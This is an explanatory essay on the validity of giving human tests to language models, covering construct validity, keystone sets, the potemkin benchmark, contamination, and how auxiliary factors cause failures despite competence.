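# Human Tests Taken by Language Models: Which Inferences About Understanding Fail

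## What a test score says about a person, and why

Teachers and psychologists use tests to find out what people understand, remember and can work out for themselves. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given many of the same tests to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these programs first to predict text in a very large body of writing, then to answer questions and follow instructions. The models often score as well as people or better, and people are inclined to interpret a model's score as they would a person's.

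A false-belief task is a short story that tests whether a child can tell what someone else wrongly believes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved such tasks at the level of a six-year-old. In another experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on one version of the task fell from 97.5% to 0% when the object in the story was placed on a box instead of in it. When a child passes, the tester concludes that the child can keep track of other people's beliefs in general. GPT-4's pass did not support that conclusion. Explaining why the same score can mean less for a model requires knowing what makes the conclusion safe for a child.

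### Constructs and items

A test consists of items, each a single question or statement. Testers usually want to use the answers to infer a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension or proneness to anxiety. Psychologists call such a quality a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Cronbach and Meehl had both sat on an American Psychological Association committee that spent the early 1950s deciding what researchers should establish about a test before anyone publishes it.

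In their imaginary example, scores on some test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an examiner tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two quantities show no tendency to rise or fall together, and 1 means that they do so in perfect step.) The correlation is enough to show how well X predicts sweating. But the claim that X measures anxiety needs further support, because X might just as well measure academic ambition.

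Cronbach and Meehl add more findings. X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness, at .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking, and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Among four diagnostic groups, patients with an anxiety state score highest and those with a psychopathic personality lowest. X barely correlates with social class, career aims or values, which is evidence against the idea that it measures ambition. We can then be fairly confident that X measures anxiety, provided that the current theory of anxiety fits all these findings.

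All of that evidence comes from people. Some of it can't be collected for a language model, which has no palms or fraternity brothers. Even for a construct that might apply to a model, such as reading comprehension, researchers would have to check whether the model's scores correlate with the same things as people's scores do.

### Reliability and item difficulty

Reliability is the consistency of scores. Testers estimate it by giving people two versions of a test and comparing the results, or by checking how well the items within one test agree. As Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, high reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, measuring an adult's shoe size gives the same result every time, but that result does not show how well the person reads.

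Some of the usual statistics need a sample of test-takers, and it is unclear what that would be for language models. It could be different models, or one model given many different instructions. Jung and colleagues treated each of their 17 models as an individual. They compared each model's answers before and after rewording the items, reversing the order of the options, or ending the prompt (the text that goes into the model) with a question mark instead of a colon. The punctuation change would not normally be worth testing on people. Lin counts this sensitivity to prompts, instability over time and the lack of stable traits among the problems that classical test theory does not address.

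The simplest measure of an item's difficulty is the share of test-takers who get it right. If 30% of twelve-year-olds answer correctly, the item is hard for twelve-year-olds. Statisticians often prefer a scale on which items and people both have positions. In the Rasch model, the plainest of these, a person of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

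When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and a person one unit above the item has a chance of about 73%.

Both measures base difficulty on the answers of particular people, so it reflects where their memory, vocabulary or patience failed. An order of difficulty that holds for pupils may not hold for a machine. Testers also rely on people's tendency to misunderstand a concept in a few typical ways, so a small set of well-chosen questions, called a keystone set, can be enough to identify everyone who has misunderstood it.

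### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a test score. This definition closely follows the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies have published together since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. Shepard (2016) calls this definition a consensus that followed a century of disagreement.

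Part of the disagreement was over how many kinds of validity there are. Cronbach and Meehl still used four. A test had predictive validity if its scores predicted a later outcome, and concurrent validity if they matched another measure taken at about the same time; both are now usually called criterion validity. It had content validity if its items were a fair sample of the material. Construct validity applied when no outcome or body of material fully defined the quality being tested. In 1995, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined all four into a single question about what the score means.

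On this view, anyone who calls a test valid must also say for whom and in what setting, because the score depends on these as well as on the items. Whether a score's meaning carries over from one group to another is, in Messick's phrase, a "persistent and perennial empirical question", which statisticians study as measurement invariance. Messick had groups of people in mind, but his article also applies the principles of validity to scores for things that are not persons, such as the quality of artistic products, so we can apply them to a program without extending them.

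A tester defends an interpretation of a score by listing the claims it depends on and looking for evidence on each. If a mathematics test decides who may enter an advanced course, the claims are that the course requires the skills tested, that scores do not depend much on how well pupils write, and that pupils with high scores do better in the course. Good evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence on another. Some claims, such as that the pupil has not memorised most of the mathematics tests ever printed, are so safe with people that no one writes them down.

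An interpretation can fail because the test leaves out important parts of the construct or because something irrelevant changes the scores. An irrelevant influence can lower scores, as in Messick's example of a test of subject knowledge that is needlessly hard to read. Analysts of differential item functioning (items that work differently in different groups) mostly look for problems of this kind. Other influences raise scores. Readers who already know the passage in a reading test well, and musicians who have practiced the piece in a sight-reading exercise, get scores that are, in Messick's words, "invalidly high".

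For a language model, the closest equivalent to already knowing the passage is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Many published tests are online with their answers, and developers collect too much web text for anyone to check by eye. To guard against this, Jung and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, reword every item, and two researchers then edited the reworded items by hand. The new wording kept the content of the published items, so the precaution addresses verbatim copies in the training data but not close ones.

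### Four tests and the limits behind them

Researchers who want to know what a model understands often test it on paraphrase, recall, reading comprehension or analogy. Inferring understanding from a good score on any of these tests relies on people being unable to do something, or not having had the chance to do it.

| Test | Inference about people | Human limit relied on | How models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
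| Paraphrase: restating a text in one's own words | The person has grasped the meaning | People lose the exact wording within a minute or so | The exact wording stays in the model's input while it writes |
| Recall: reproducing a passage from memory | The person organised the passage into a meaningful whole | People remember less of what makes no sense to them | The model can copy from its input whether or not the passage makes sense |
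| Reading comprehension: answering questions on a new passage | The answers come from reading the passage | Few readers know the content beforehand | The training text may include the passage, its subject matter or the questions |
| Analogy: carrying a relation over to new terms | The person worked out the relation | Few people have met many such items | The training text includes many such items, and developers reward right answers |

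Asking people to put something in their own words is an old check of understanding, which Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, traces back to Socrates. A good paraphrase can share no words with the original, as in Wahle's example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". Deleting "not" from a sentence, by contrast, leaves nearly all the words in place but reverses the meaning.

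The check works because people forget exact wording quickly. In an experiment from the 1960s, ninety-six people listened to 24 taped passages. After each passage they heard one sentence and judged whether it was identical to one in the passage or had changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, such as from active to passive. When the test sentence came right after the original, listeners did well on every kind. After another 80 to 160 syllables, which is less than a minute of speech, they were near chance on changes of form but still good at noticing changes of meaning.

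Someone who restates a passage a few minutes after hearing it has little to work from except its meaning. A careful teacher has pupils close the book first, because a pupil who can see the text can swap in synonyms one at a time while understanding little of it. A language model in effect always has the book open, because its context (the text it has as input) contains the passage word for word while it writes.

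People are quick to draw the inference anyway. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's program Eliza kept up a conversation mainly by turning users' statements back into questions. By Wahle's account, Weizenbaum's secretary came to believe she was having meaningful discussions with it.

Recall tests depend on a different fact about memory. In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a passage about a procedure in which "you arrange things into different groups". The procedure is washing clothes, but the passage never mentions clothes or washing. InThinking's teaching page *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* reports that, of 52 people, 18 learned the topic before they heard the passage, 17 learned it only afterwards and 17 never learned it. Everyone rated their comprehension from 1 to 7, then had five minutes to write down what they remembered. Two judges scored what they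 wrote against a list of 18 ideas.

The review *The Influence of Prior Knowledge on Memory* reports that people who were told beforehand that a passage was about laundry understood and recalled more of it than people who were never told. In a companion experiment, background given only after the passage was no substitute for background given before it. The participants all knew about laundry already, so the difference depended on whether they could use that knowledge while they listened.

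The effect is solid but moderate. When 130 undergraduates later studied either this passage or another of Bransford and Johnson's, those who had the key to it recalled 59% of the ideas and those who lacked it recalled 42%. We can therefore infer little about any one person from a middling score. In *The role of context in the encoding of information*, Alba, Alexander and colleagues (1981) gave people the passages with or without a title. The title improved comprehension and recall but made no difference to recognition. It seems that readers who had not understood the passage had stored much of it but could not recall it unaided. Recall is therefore evidence of understanding largely because unaided retrieval is hard for people and a meaningful structure makes it easier. A model with the passage in its context doesn't have this difficulty, and could copy out a list of random words just as well.

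Pupils are supposed to find the answers to a reading test in the passage, so test writers look for passages that pupils are unlikely to have met. Some pupils will still know more about the subject than others, but their advantage stays small as long as most pupils know little about it. It is hard to assume that a model knows little. A person who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would read about three billion words in seventy years, whereas developers train current models on trillions. A passage about otters may be new to a twelve-year-old even though the training text contained everything in it. Contamination is only part of the problem, because a model that never trained on the passage or its questions may still have trained on the facts.

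To solve an analogy item, a person has to find the relation between two terms and apply it to others. For example, if abc changes to abd, most people say that ijk should change to ijl, because they notice that the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. The tester infers that they worked out the relation during the test. This inference is reasonable for someone who has seen a few dozen such puzzles in their life, but less so for someone who has just had a year of coaching and may have learned a method for exactly this kind of item.

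Models are closer to the coached candidate. Their training text includes puzzle collections, worked solutions and research papers about these puzzles. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses like those that were rewarded, either by human raters or by an automatic check of the answer. If the check covers only the final answer, a shortcut that happens to give the right letter gets the same reward as working out the relation properly. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right letter, but it matters to someone who wants to claim that the model reasons by analogy, because that claim extends to alphabets and relations on which the model never trained.

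## Theory: when a human test is valid for a machine

A test can include only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept. Yet a pupil who answers ten questions about triangles correctly gets credit for understanding triangles in general. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out what a tester has to assume for this to be reasonable, first with people and then with language models.

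### Keystone sets

The framework starts with the set X of all strings (pieces of text) relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, X contains poems and possible definitions of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if not. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. A person understands the concept if their interpretation is f\* and misunderstands it otherwise.

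In principle there are a great many ways to misunderstand. Even if X had only 20 strings, there would be 2^20 interpretations, or just over a million. People use very few of them. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haiku that are all wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues call the set of interpretations that people can have F_h. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

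if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

"Minimal" means that if the tester dropped any string from S, some human misunderstanding would go undetected. F_l is the corresponding set of interpretations for any possible language model. The main result is that a keystone set is a valid test of models if F_l = F_h. If a model gets everything in S right but has a wrong interpretation, each string it gets wrong is a potemkin, named after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

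The result is correct, but its condition is stronger than it needs to be. In their abstract, Mancoridis and colleagues go further and write that benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for models) are "only valid tests if" models misunderstand concepts as people do. That doesn't follow from the framework. For S to work on models, it is enough that

no f in F_l other than f\* agrees with f\* on every x in S.

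Even if models misunderstand a concept in ways that no person has, the test would detect the misunderstanding as long as each of those ways leads to at least one wrong answer on S.

Suppose, for example, that the correct rule for a haiku is simply three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people either know this rule, believe the pattern is 5-8-5, or think any three lines will do. A single question, whether a given 5-8-5 poem is a haiku, is then a keystone set, because only someone with the correct rule will say no.

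| Rule | Who might follow it | 5-8-5 poem about a frog | 5-7-5 poem about a frog | 5-7-5 poem about a parking ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | People and models | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5-8-5 | People | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Any three lines | People | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Any poem of up to 18 syllables | A model | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5-7-5, but only about nature | A model | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

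If the only mistaken rule among models were "any poem of up to 18 syllables", F_l would differ from F_h, but the question would still be a valid test, because a model using that rule would wrongly accept a 5-8-5 poem. But a model that accepts 5-7-5 poems only when they are about nature correctly rejects the 5-8-5 poem and passes. The poem about the parking ticket is a potemkin because this model wrongly rejects it.

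The tester could add that poem to the test, but would have to think of it first. Teachers know from experience which mistakes pupils make about haiku, but nobody has comparable knowledge about models, and the next model may make different mistakes.

Learning theorists had been studying nearly the same problem since the early 1990s, when Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many examples a helpful teacher needs to convey a concept. Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, define a teaching set for a concept c in a class C as a set of examples such that every other concept in C disagrees with c on at least one of them. A keystone set is defined the same way, except that it must also be minimal. A set of examples is a teaching set only relative to a class, so whether an exam tests understanding depends on whose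 misunderstandings it has to exclude.

Some classes have no short test. Moran and colleagues describe a class of concepts over n strings in which one concept accepts nothing and each of the other n concepts accepts a different single string. To make sure that a learner has the concept that accepts nothing, a teacher must go through all n strings, because the learner might accept any string left out. Similarly, if a model could be wrong about just one poem in the world, and it could be any poem, only a test that included every poem would prove that the model had the correct rule.

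For most purposes, though, a model that was wrong about a single poem would still understand haiku. The framework doesn't allow for this, because it counts any interpretation other than f\* as wrong. A potemkin shows that a model's interpretation is imperfect, and how much that matters depends on how many potemkins there are and where they occur.

The human half of the framework is also too neat. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students can and do memorise definitions and typical problems without understanding them deeply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues give no method for proving that a given set of questions is a keystone set. Both points are fair. They don't refute the framework, because under it a definition is not a keystone for a concept if people can recite it without understanding the concept. But they mean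 that F_h has to be found by testing people. Mancoridis and colleagues grant that we might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times.

The theory also simplifies by assuming that each test-taker has one fixed interpretation. A model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, and a model sometimes produces a text as an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, denies that it is one. Such a model has no single f, so answering S correctly once does not guarantee that it will answer S correctly again, let alone the rest of X.

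### How much a pass is worth

Since even people sometimes pass a test without understanding, it helps to replace "proves" with a probability. Here is a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that half of some group of test-takers understand a concept, and that 95% of those who understand it pass the test. Let q be the share of those who don't understand it but pass anyway. By Bayes' rule,

P(understands, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × q)

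If q is 5%, a pass raises the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.95. If q is 60%, it rises only to 0.61. The questions, pass mark and score can be the same in both cases. A teacher who has used an exam for years has some idea of q for pupils, but it is a mistake to assume that q is the same for a model.

A longer test does not necessarily lower q. The mistaken rule that haiku must be about nature gives the right answer on every 5-8-5 poem, so a model that followed it would pass a hundred such questions as easily as one. To lower q, the test needs a question on which the mistaken rule and the correct one give different answers.

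Clinical neuropsychologists have a similar problem, since a patient's score may not reflect the ability that a test measures if, for instance, the patient is not trying. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), neuropsychologists therefore decide first whether a score reflects the ability, using indicators that do not depend on the score. The paper proposes that a model's score, likewise, is evidence of an ability only after the tester has excluded the other ways of producing it, each with its own indicator. This is a sensible working rule, and each exclusion lowers q. Taken literally, it is a little too strict, because a pass is still some evidence of understanding, though weak, even when q is 60%.

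### What a score still predicts

One inference is still valid, whatever rule the model follows. If a model answers 95% of a random sample of questions correctly, we can expect it to answer about 95% of another random sample from the same source correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues make this point about questions from AP exams, which American pupils take for university credit. With a sample of 100 questions, the standard error of that 95% would be about two percentage points.

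The same reasoning limits how wrong a model with a perfect score is likely to be. If a model's rule gives the wrong answer on 10% of all the strings in X, the chance that it gets 30 randomly chosen strings right is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Moran and colleagues use a similar argument in one of their proofs. The argument works without a list of likely misunderstandings, but it requires the questions to be a random sample from X, and exam questions are not. An examiner could ask for thousands of definitions, and nothing else, without finding a model's mistakes about poems.

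Contamination makes "the same source" a stricter condition than it sounds. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model that trained on a published benchmark to a student who received the question paper in advance. The model's score on last year's published questions may poorly predict its score on next year's, even if the same examiners write both sets to the same specification.

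People usually want to know something beyond the test result, such as whether the model can do a job that is nothing like an exam. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people judging from what a model had got right or wrong where else it would succeed. These judgements followed a pattern regular enough for software to predict, but the models' successes did not follow it. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because seeing good answers led people to trust the models on questions they would get wrong.

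A claim that a model can reason or understand what it reads goes even further. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) classes most such capabilities as theoretical properties, in effect constructs, and requires researchers to test their theory of a capability before they infer the capability from a score.

### A small program that passed IQ tests

The worry is older than language models. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that uses keywords to identify the type of question. For number sequences, it tries a few standard patterns. Given 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, it can detect that each number is the sum of the two before it plus 2, so 32 comes next. For questions that need letters to complete one word and begin another, such as wi.. and ..nt, it searches a word list until it finds letters that fit both, such as "se" (wise,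 sent).

The program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100. It scored above 100 on eight of them, and its highest score was 112.5. Its two lowest scores were 59 and 60. Sanghi and Dowe note that it had the most difficulty with tests of general knowledge and language.

These scores somewhat overstate the program's ability. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions into a format it could process. For question types it couldn't handle, including anything with pictures, they gave it the average marks for guessing. A small change in a question's wording could make it fail. Even so, eight scores above 100 are remarkable, since the program was a third-year undergraduate's project that took up a quarter of one semester (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*).

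A person who scores 112 can presumably also follow a conversation and learn a card game. Testers can assume this because, in people, the ability to continue number sequences tends to go along with many other abilities. The program could continue number sequences but lacked those other abilities. For software written to fit a test's format, q can be close to 100%.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were replying to the intelligence researcher Douglas Detterman, who in 2011 had challenged AI developers to enter their programs for a specially designed set of IQ tests. They had no doubt that experts could find questions that the average person would get right and the program would get wrong. But programmers would then improve the program, and the experts would have to find new questions. They compared this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, which have to be replaced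 whenever software learns to read them. Questions chosen because current machines fail them are good for telling people from machines, but there is no reason to think that they measure intelligence particularly well.

They also argue that machines have no equivalent of the human population on which IQ tests depend. An IQ of 100 means the average for people, but they call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous". Questions that people find harder also need not be harder for a machine, since someone could easily write a program that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones.

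Their remedy is a universal test, valid for people, animals and machines, with difficulty levels derived from mathematics. Hernández-Orallo had already helped to design a similar test in the 1990s, using number and letter sequences that ranged in complexity from 7 to 14, where complexity was roughly the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the sequence. People's scores correlated well with their scores on IQ tests, but the 960-line program then did slightly better than people on this test too. Defining difficulty without reference to people evidently doesn't prevent a program built for the format from scoring well, so the remedy is less convincing than the criticism. The search for a remedy has continued, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls for tests designed for machines.

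It is much harder to believe that a language model's score comes from a handful of tricks, because the model can handle reworded questions and thousands of tasks for which nobody wrote special code. The small program proves that something can pass an intelligence test without being intelligent, but not how often a system with much broader abilities does so.

### Failing despite competence

So far the danger has been that a machine passes a test without understanding, but an intelligent machine may also fail one. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, separate the two problems. A test is sufficient if everything that passes it is intelligent, and necessary if everything intelligent passes it. They doubt that human intelligence tests are either when the test-taker is a machine. Practice improves people's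 scores only to a limited extent, but programmers can build a machine solely for the test, so a pass is not sufficient. Many tests also require candidates to understand spoken or written instructions, so an intelligent test-taker may fail for lack of the right kind of instruction. Researchers who test animals use rewards instead for this reason.

This can happen with people as well. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and could communicate only slowly through a machine. He would have been at a severe disadvantage on a conventional intelligence test, but nobody would have concluded that he was unintelligent.

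When a language model fails a task, critics often conclude that it lacks the underlying competence, according to Millière and Rathkopf (2024) in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They distinguish performance, which is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. Psychologists allow for both possibilities in people, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who test language models nearly always look for the equivalent of cheating and seldom for the equivalent of panic. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that failure always shows a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are causes of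 failure other than a lack of competence.

Some of these factors lie in the task. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a tester can ask it which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The tester can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. In a study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand that has little to do with using grammar correctly.

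The demands can also be unequal. In another of their examples, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the task. When a different researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

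Another factor is how much computation the model can do before it answers. Many models fail problems when they have to answer at once but solve them when they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf's neatest example is an experimental model called Huginn, which can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the tester chooses. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ... were too big. With the model and the question unchanged, Huginn favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

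Researchers who trained small networks on a form of addition found that a network could develop a general method while answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with that method. Its performance on new sums improved fully only after further training removed the memorised answers.

In the invented calculation above, auxiliary factors change the share of those with understanding who pass, which was set at 95%. With that share and q at 5%, a fail lowers the probability of understanding from 0.5 to 0.05. If auxiliary factors reduce the share to half, a fail lowers the probability only to about 0.34.

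Anyone who wants to defend a model can excuse each failure by blaming some auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf treat an extra task demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the competence being tested. An experiment can settle the first condition, but the second depends on what we take the competence to include. Researchers disagree about this even in simple cases, such as whether counting letters is part of solving a letter puzzle by analogy. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside the model to see what causes its failures, but warn that researchers can find a mechanism that seems meaningful yet contributes little to what the network does.

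The other bias they describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a model which succeeds at a task by a different method from people has no real competence at it. They argue that a model can add if its method works for all sums, even if no person uses that method. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the table.

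The keystone framework is compatible with this, because an interpretation records only which strings a test-taker accepts, not how it decides. By this definition, a model whose method of recognising haiku is nothing like a person's still understands them if it accepts every haiku and nothing else. Human-like errors would be a condition of a fair test only under the stronger claim that models must also misunderstand haiku as people do.

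One argument for using people as the standard is that human thought is the only undisputed example we have of thinking with language, and that models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept people as the place to start looking, but they object to making human features a requirement by definition. If running on a brain is part of what "understanding" means, then no computer can understand anything, and no experiment could be evidence either way.

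None of these arguments gives a value for q. One potemkin in one model refutes the claim that passing a keystone set proves understanding in every model, but it doesn't show whether potemkins are rare enough for teachers' exams to work on models much as they do on pupils, or so common that a pass means very little. F_l covers every possible language model, including ones nobody will ever build, but the interpretations that matter in practice are those found in the models developers train. To find out which interpretations those are, researchers have to ask questions from outside the keystone set, for example by asking a model to define a haiku and then write one.

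## Experiments pairing explanation with use: definitions and paraphrase

Teachers often accept a good definition as evidence of understanding, because a pupil who can define a haiku can usually recognise one too. Researchers doubted this inference for models before anyone called its failures potemkins. In 2024 a team asked GPT-4 and other models questions about AI-generated text, and the models frequently answered wrongly. In Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, team member Nouha Dziri calls this "a paradox compared to how humans actually operate", since people need to understand something before they can write it correctly.

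### The potemkin benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models explain a concept correctly but fail to use it. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Each model had to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. Their grading was fairly strict; a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to include both the rhyme scheme and the metre.

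A correct definition served as the keystone. The model then had to use the concept in three kinds of task:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether a given example is a true instance of the concept.
- **Generating:** producing an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance, for example by completing a haiku with a piece missing.

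The dataset has 3,159 labelled data points. The potemkin rate is the proportion of questions a model got wrong, counting only questions about concepts it had defined correctly. Overall, the rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

These three numbers are not on the same scale. Someone who guesses gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying:

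potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A classification rate of 1 then means that the model did no better than chance, and 0.55 means that it got about 27% of the answers wrong. The other two rates are not doubled, so models failed 40% of the generating and editing tasks. Classifying was therefore the easiest of the three, although its rate is the highest. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* says that the doubling makes the results harder to interpret, but it mistakenly halves all three columns instead of only the classification column.

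The results also differ a lot between domains. The table gives the unweighted average share of wrong answers across the seven models, with the doubling undone.

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Who or what supplied the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% | Mostly Mancoridis and colleagues themselves |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% | Economics PhD students for classifying, software for the rest |
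| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% | Psychologists hired online, by majority vote |

Models often failed to recognise a psychological bias but wrote good examples of one, even when they had to illustrate two biases and avoid a third. In game theory, they recognised examples fairly well but usually failed to produce them. A lack of the relevant concepts does not easily explain both patterns, and the tasks probably account for much of the difference.

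One of the game theory tasks was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. An economics student who understands Pareto optimality might still need scrap paper and several attempts. The side conditions may be what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary factors, which cause failures without any lack of competence. Each model also wrote only one response per concept, so Gemini's potemkin rate of 1.00 for generating in game theory rests on nine responses at most.

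The labels for classifying biases have a different weakness, which is that experts could easily disagree about them. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias. In one post, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive and never lets him see her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he was showing naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives. If they split two to one, a model that agreed with the dissenter would count as wrong. The game theory examples leave less room for disagreement, and models classified those best.

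In some cases, neither side conditions nor doubtful labels can explain the failure. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it said they don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a definition alone is too weak a keystone. In a simulation, they also required a model to answer some classification questions correctly, then checked whether it could answer ten more. Enlarging the keystone set improved the results only modestly. This suggests that the problem goes beyond memorised definitions, but ten further correct answers is a demanding criterion. A test-taker who is right 95% of the time on each question would get ten in a row only about 60% of the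 time (0.95^10).

The high pass rate for definitions causes a further difficulty, because a question that nearly every test-taker answers correctly, whether human or model, does little to separate those who understand from those who don't. The models gave 211 correct definitions and only 13 incorrect ones. They might use a concept better when they can define it than when they can't, as pupils presumably do, but 13 cases are too few to find out.

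### Models that grade themselves

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a mistaken but consistent idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models each write five true and five false examples of every concept, 2,880 in all. In a separate query, each model then judged whether each of its own examples was an instance of the concept. The nine were the seven models from the main benchmark plus o1-mini and o3-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

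The models disagreed with themselves 11% of the time. The paper doubles this figure too, and reports it as an incoherence score of 0.22. Rates for individual models ranged from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 disagreed with 52% of its own game theory examples, about the rate expected from random guessing.

Incoherence isn't closely related to the main results. Claude 3.5 had the lowest potemkin rates for generating and editing but was one of the two most incoherent models. DeepSeek-R1's answers were inconsistent only 2% of the time, yet it failed about half of the editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same concept. That is plausible for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1's failures seem more likely to come from a consistent misunderstanding or from a task that is hard for other reasons.

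Their other automated procedure starts from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions and answer them. It also had to write subtly wrong answers, so that a model that approved everything would not look consistent. The same model then judged all these answers in new queries. On average, its judgements differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling.

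Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer was wrong or the judgement was, and a wrong answer that the model approves goes uncounted. But this is a lower bound on how often something goes wrong somewhere in two steps, and the error rate for a single step can be lower. Suppose that a model answers wrongly with probability e and, independently, misjudges an answer with the same probability. It disagrees with itself when exactly one of these things happens, so the disagreement rate is

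2e(1 − e)

For this to be 31%, e needs to be only about 19%.

An error also doesn't always show that the model misunderstands the concept. In the paper's example, Claude correctly identified second cousins in the original question. It then wrote a new question about two people, in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then judged that answer wrong. Many people who know what a second cousin is would also lose count of the generations.

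### The missing human control group

The benchmark has no human control group. This matters more than usual because, under the framework, a definition is a keystone only if everyone who can give it also understands the concept. To test whether the 32 definitions were keystones, the researchers would have had to ask people to define the concepts and then do the same tasks. Without that comparison, we know that models often failed after giving a correct definition, but we don't know whether people would have failed less often.

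The concepts include accismus, a feigned refusal of something one wants, and anacoluthon, a sudden break in the grammar of a sentence. A person could memorise both definitions in a minute and still misjudge examples a week later. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues that people can also give examples of something without being able to define it. Its author nevertheless thinks that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did, which is a reasonable guess, and that the results are at least some evidence that models generalise badly.

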